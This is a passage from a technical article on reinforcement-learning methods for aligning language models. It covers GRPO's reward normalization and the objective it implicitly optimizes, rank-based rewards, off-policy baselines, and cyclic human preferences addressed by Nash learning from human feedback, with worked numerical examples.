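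Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the larger spread of win rates. But their method divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in spread. If the comparisons put four images in a clear order, the win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Win rates therefore don't prevent GRPO from amplifying a trivial difference. The improvement more likely comes from a judge that orders similar images more reliably, as they also suggest. An experiment could separate these explanations by converting the original scores into win rates without changing the judge.

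### Using only the order within a group

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, came closer to that experiment, because they kept the reward model and discarded the sizes of its gaps. Their method, GPRS, gives each answer the share of the group, including itself, whose scores it equals or beats:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{G}\,\bigl(\text{number of answers } j \text{ with } r_i \ge r_j\bigr).$$

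It then subtracts the group's average share but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They reason that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which answers people prefer, so its ranking of answers is more trustworthy than its exact scores.

The difference from GRPO is clearest when one score is far too high. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 30.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GPRS advantage |
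|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.66 | −0.375 |
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.50 | +0.125 |
| 30 | +1.73 | +0.375 |

Under GRPO, the outlier makes the other three answers, including the second best, look almost equally bad. GPRS pushes the second-best answer up. But if the outlier is a bad answer that the reward model overrates, both methods reward it most, because it still ranks first when only the order of the rewards is used.

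Zhu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPRS did better than GRPO and REINFORCE++, and its results varied less with the size of the reward model. On reasoning tasks, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, GPRS did about as well as or better than methods that normalize rewards.

They also proved that, with unlimited samples and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, the updated policy beats the previous one at least half the time. The reward model's outputs determine which policy wins, so this guarantee doesn't protect against the reward model's mistakes.

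Because the definition counts a tie as a win, GPRS learns much more from easy prompts than from hard ones when rewards are pass/fail. If one of eight answers is correct, it equals or beats all eight and gets a share of 1, while each wrong answer equals seven and gets 0.875, a gap of only 0.125. If seven answers are correct, the gap is 0.875. GRPO treats the two cases alike. Counting a tie as half a win would make the gap 0.5 in every mixed group.

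### The objective that GRPO optimizes

Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Vojnovic and Yun derived the corresponding formula for GRPO with a KL penalty. They looked for a stationary policy, one that further training would leave unchanged, and ignored GRPO's limits on the size of each update.

Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage of answer $y$ when the policy itself writes the other answers in the group. At a stationary policy, every answer that still has some probability satisfies

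$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}.$$

Unlike in the usual formula, $a(y)$ depends on the policy as well as the answer. A correct answer has a large advantage when most of the policy's answers are wrong, and that advantage shrinks as the policy improves. The curve is also $1/(1-x)$ instead of an exponential.

The curve comes from how GRPO calculates the penalty. For each sampled answer, it computes

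$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1.$$

The average of this quantity over the policy's own answers equals the KL divergence from the reference model. But its gradient doesn't account for how changing the policy also changes how often it produces each answer. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. With groups of two and $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, no answer can fall below 1/26 of its reference probability at a stationary policy.

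The table compares the two objectives at that value of $\beta$ for a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference model gives the better answer a probability of 10%, and the entries show that answer's probability after training is complete.

| Rewards | Reward minus KL penalty | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Over 99.99% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 12% | 96% | 99.9% |

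The usual objective moves the policy only slightly when the gap in reward is tiny, while GRPO makes the better answer dominant whether the gap is tiny or large. This is an advantage if the rewards come from a reliable test and a serious problem if a gap of 0.01 is noise. With groups of two, the better answer would end up with a probability of at least 96%, however unlikely it was under the reference model, provided its probability there was not zero. Training may not reach that point, though, because a policy that gives an answer once in a million attempts would hardly ever sample it.

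Vojnovic and Yun also examined the effect of undoing each change. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward part of the objective match ordinary RLHF, apart from a constant factor. Calculating the penalty so that its gradient is correct restores the exponential curve. With both corrections, the stationary policy is essentially that of reward maximization under a KL penalty. So the division and the way the penalty is calculated change the goal of training, while comparing answers with their group's average doesn't by itself change it.

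In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the reward also has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. When the policy settles on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks, so the penalty for departing from the reference model weakens just as the policy becomes more extreme.

*DAPO* omits the penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. With a single prompt and no penalty, both objectives favour putting all the probability on the best answer. With several prompts, the division matters because it determines how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

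Several papers from 2026 still divide by the standard deviation. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a model to play Go, also keeps the KL penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation for stability. A constant of 0.01 would reduce the advantages for scores of 0.51 and 0.50 from ±1 to ±0.33, but researchers usually choose a much smaller one. Companies may normalize rewards differently from these research papers when they train their largest models.

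### Learning from an older policy's answers

Generating answers is slow, so some systems reuse them. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one program generates answers from a saved copy of the policy, and another fine-tunes the policy on those answers, weighted or filtered by reward. The saved copy is updated only occasionally. This simplifies the software, but the answers no longer come from the policy being trained, so the baseline affects more than noise.

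Let $\mu(y)$ be the older policy's probability for an answer. Without a correction for the mismatch, the baseline contributes

$$-b\sum_y \mu(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

to the average update. If $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same, the sum is zero, as it was for ordinary REINFORCE. Otherwise, the sum is the direction in which the policy would move if it were trained to imitate the older policy's answers. A higher baseline pushes the policy away from the older one, and a lower baseline pulls it back.

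Suppose the older policy gives a correct answer A and a wrong answer B half the time each, and never gives a third answer, C. The current policy gives C 20% of the time, and each answer has its own logit. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, and a step of size 1 changes C's logit by an expected $-0.2\,(0.5 - b)$, where $b$ is the baseline. C's logit therefore rises by 0.02 with a baseline of 0.6 and falls by 0.02 with a baseline of 0.4, even though C was never sampled. The rise under the higher baseline resembles displacement in DPO.

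In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied this choice of baseline and proved that their algorithm improves the policy when the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. They concluded that when answers come from an older policy, training should rely more on successes than on failures. The current policy may no longer make the older policy's mistakes, so there is less to gain from suppressing them. They tested this in a simple simulated choice task and by training language models on reasoning problems.

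One can lower the baseline from the group mean to the mean minus a small amount $\delta$. With one correct answer in eight and $\delta = 0.1$, the push on the correct answer rises from 0.875 to 0.975, and the push on each wrong answer shrinks from −0.125 to −0.025. Groups whose answers all earn the same reward also produce updates again, since each answer gets a push of +0.1. This includes groups where every answer is wrong, so training slightly reinforces some mistakes.

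*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the shift as a regularizer that makes the policy imitate responses from its older version, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a similar account. On this interpretation, the lower baseline helps by keeping the policy close to answers whose rewards are known, much as a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) instead describes the method as raising the baseline and favouring failures, the reverse of Arnal and colleagues' description.

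*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested a lowered baseline on Qwen3-8B-Base and found a modest benefit. In one setting, the average benchmark score rose from 46.4 to 48.5, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks.

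## Preferences that no single score can represent

GRPO compares answers within a group, but each answer already has its own score. DPO also assumes that such scores exist, although it doesn't calculate them separately. Scores put the answers to a prompt in order, so they can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Three groups of judges

Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

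No score can agree with these majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so if judges compare every pair equally often, it wins half overall. Only equal scores reproduce this, so the model predicts even odds for every pair, and collecting more data doesn't help.

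The problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that if no pair ties, a reward function can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

Some preference cycles don't affect the choice of the best answer. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth narrowly beats each of them. A Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would also give the fourth answer the highest score.

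### Cycles in one person and in a population

A single judge can have cyclic preferences. Suppose A is slightly more accurate than B, and B slightly more accurate than C, but C is the best written and A the worst. A judge who ignores small differences in accuracy prefers B to A and C to B for their writing. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is too large to ignore, so the judge prefers A to C.

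The classic work on such cycles is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that people's choices contain cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes the question as long studied.

Pooling can produce a cycle even if every judge is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people score three answers:

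| Answer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person has an absolute score for every answer, but their pooled comparisons don't rank the answers. If Person 3 gave A 12 points instead of 9, A would have the highest average, but every comparison would stay the same. Averaging the scores can break a cycle, but only if a point means the same to each person, and comparisons can't show whether it does.

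Policies can form a cycle even if everyone agrees on the quality of each answer. Each row of the table can be read as a policy with three equally likely answers, where the numbers are their agreed quality. The first policy then beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. There is still a best policy, which is to always give the answer worth 9.

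### How often judgements form cycles

Most published rates of cycles come from language models acting as judges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four such judges compared summaries of 30 documents, each summarized by eight systems. Depending on the judge, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles. Each document had 56 triples, so 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

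There seem to be no comparable rates of cyclic preferences for people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which found a rate of 2.0% in one set of GPT-4o's judgements, says there is no curated data set of cyclic human preferences. Researchers have instead constructed cycles to train models on. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, takes answers rated on several qualities and changes which quality decides each comparison, so that the preferences form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses similar data and reports that its model learns the cycles almost perfectly. This shows that a model can represent cycles, but because the cycles were constructed, it doesn't show how often judges produce them.

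Ordinary mistakes also produce cycles. If a judge has a consistent order but gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle among three answers is $e(1-e)$. Errors on 4% of comparisons would make 3.8% of triples cyclic. In the study of summaries, the highest rate for any judge on a single document was 30.4%, compared with an average of 25% for a judge who tossed a coin. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* denies that the cycles are random noise, but a judge who guesses only when summaries are about equally good would also produce few cycles overall and many on a few documents.

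Evidence from models' own preferences also suggests that many cycles are mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. Part of the reason is that some models strongly favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. But mistakes may not explain every cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a model's repeated choices may come from several consistent orderings, which can form a cycle when pooled, just as different people's rankings can.

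Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that cycles should be common. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. They also proved that if at least three people rank the answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This also holds when people tend to favour some answers, as long as no answer is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another. That condition probably fails when everyone can see that an answer is wrong. One cycle among thousands of answers may also have little effect on a policy.

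### Scores that depend on the other answers

Even without a cycle, the answer with the highest fitted score can depend on which alternatives the judges saw. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a population in which 40% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 60% rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others 60% of the time. But X always beats Y, so X wins 70% of its comparisons overall, against 60% for Z, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives X the highest score. The fit predicts that X beats Z 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. In the simulation, RLHF gave X a probability close to 1.

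If judges had compared only X and Z, Z would have had the higher score. Adding Y, which nobody ranks first, gives X the higher score instead. One can still defend X as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, but its advantage over Z depends on Y being in the data.

Munos and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. If the model can't reproduce every pair's win rate, changing how often each answer appears can change the gaps between the scores. In the Condorcet example, suppose the policy generates A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, −0.17 for B and +0.17 for C. C scores highest because it beats A, which is now the most common opponent.

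Leaving out a pair has a larger effect. If judges compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A, the fitted model ranks A first and predicts that it beats C 80% of the time, although C would win two thirds of those comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this sensitivity to which pairs are compared as a key limitation of RLHF.

### A policy that no other policy beats

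Munos and colleagues' method, Nash learning from human feedback, dispenses with scores. It first trains a comparison model, which reads two answers to a prompt and estimates $P(y \succ y')$, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With unlimited data, this estimate doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, though limited data still make it less reliable for rare pairs. The method then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

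$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and a judge picks the better one. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can win more often by switching to another policy.

In the Condorcet example, let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates against opponents that always give A, B or C are, respectively,

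$$\tfrac12 + \frac{c-b}{6}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \frac{a-c}{6}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \frac{b-a}{6}.$$

The three fractions add up to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is negative and some opponent wins more than half the time. They are all zero only when $a = b = c = \tfrac13$, so the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

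An answer's probability at the equilibrium can depend on comparisons that don't involve it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55% of the time. The equilibrium is again one third each. If C's win rate against A rises to 90% and nothing else changes, B's probability rises to 80%, while A and C fall to 10% each. B gains because A, the only answer that beats it, now loses to C much more often.

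The game also reduces the effect of small changes in the population. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the judges, A gets a slightly higher score than the others. Without a KL penalty, fully optimized RLHF would always produce A, although 66% of the judges prefer C to A. The Nash equilibrium changes only slightly, to 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C. A KL penalty reduces this contrast. The highest and lowest scores are only about 0.03 apart, so with $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Munos and colleagues used for RLHF, training would multiply the odds of A over C by only about 1.7.

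Winning comparisons and earning a high average reward are different goals even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues consider three answers with scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and policies that must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time earns an average of 0.73, more than always giving the third. But the third answer beats this mixture 50.5% of the time. The two measures favor different policies because the average score reflects how good the second answer is, not just how often it wins.

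### Learning by self-play

Training two policies against each other could find this equilibrium, but it is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough, because both players face the same game. In their method, self-play preference optimization, the policy produces several outputs, a judge or comparison model compares them, and each output's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy. The Pref-GRPO method for image generation uses the same kind of reward.

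This reward changes as the policy changes, even though people's preferences stay fixed. If a policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, C's expected reward is about 0.57, A's is 0.50 and B's is 0.43. Training makes C more common, which raises B's reward because B usually beats C. B then becomes more common, and A's reward rises. The policy can therefore keep circling the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues prove only that the average of the policies over training approaches the equilibrium.

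A developer usually wants to release the final policy, not an average of hundreds of earlier ones. Munos and colleagues addressed this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the current policy competes against a mixture of itself and the reference model. At each step, the current policy writes one answer, its opponent writes another, and the comparison model estimates the first answer's chance of winning. The update uses this chance minus one half, with a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues proved that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, but only for an idealized version that stores a separate probability for every answer.

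### What the experiments found

Swamy and colleagues tested their self-play method on preferences pooled from three simulated populations of various sizes. Self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In simulated control tasks where the comparisons did follow a true reward, self-play learned as well as or better than the reward-model method. It also did better when the agent had to maximize its total reward while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the task below a limit. The reward model scored each moment separately, so it couldn't easily represent a rule about part of the task.

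However, self-play did noticeably worse in some tasks when the researchers randomly reversed some comparisons. A reward model averages out such errors across many comparisons, whereas their version of self-play used each comparison directly. They didn't test language models.

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Their comparison model agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged the trained policies' summaries. The mixing weight in the table is the weight given to the reference model in the opponent.

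| Mixing weight | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it less often than the other policies did, probably because it exploited errors in the comparison model. The best policy beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, but this is the highest of several results, and the win rates move up and down between neighbouring weights. Munos and colleagues say a fair comparison is difficult because RLHF and Nash learning used different models, and that they wanted to show the method works in practice, not that it is superior.

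The full results contain a cycle. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. Each result has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points, so the cycle could easily be noise.

The October 2026 overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still cites the 59.8% result. Nobody appears to have published a large-scale comparison using human preferences known to contain cycles, which would be the best test of the method's main advantage.

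### Costs and mixed answers

Comparing every pair of answers takes more computation than scoring each answer. Eight answers to a prompt require 8 reward-model evaluations or 28 pairwise comparisons. Swamy and colleagues reduced the computation in their control tasks by comparing each attempt with 10 to 100 stored ones, but a language model needs new comparisons for each prompt. Group methods such as GRPO already generate several answers to each prompt, so the only extra work is judging them.

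A comparison model also makes some errors that a model scoring one answer at a time can't. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o tended to favour whichever answer came first. Developers can reduce this bias by presenting each pair in both orders, which takes twice as much compute.

If most cycles are mistakes, reproducing them does more harm than good. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as signs of unreliable judgements and filters them out, but acknowledges that this may discard valid preferences when answers have different strengths. Repeating the same comparisons many times would help separate the two cases, because random errors should average out while a real cycle should remain.

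Even if the cycles are real, a random mixture may not be what users want. In the Condorcet example, always giving A gives one group its favourite, another its second choice and the third its last. The equal mixture gives everyone an equal chance of getting their first, second or last choice. This is fairer, but the average rank of the answers people receive is the same. A system with data on which group each user belongs to could do better by giving each group its favourite.

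The equilibrium doesn't always randomize. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a KL penalty, it gives the same answer every time if a majority prefers that answer to each alternative. This is reassuring for questions with a clearly correct answer, but it limits the claim that Nash learning preserves minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium always gives that answer, and the other 40% never get the one they prefer.
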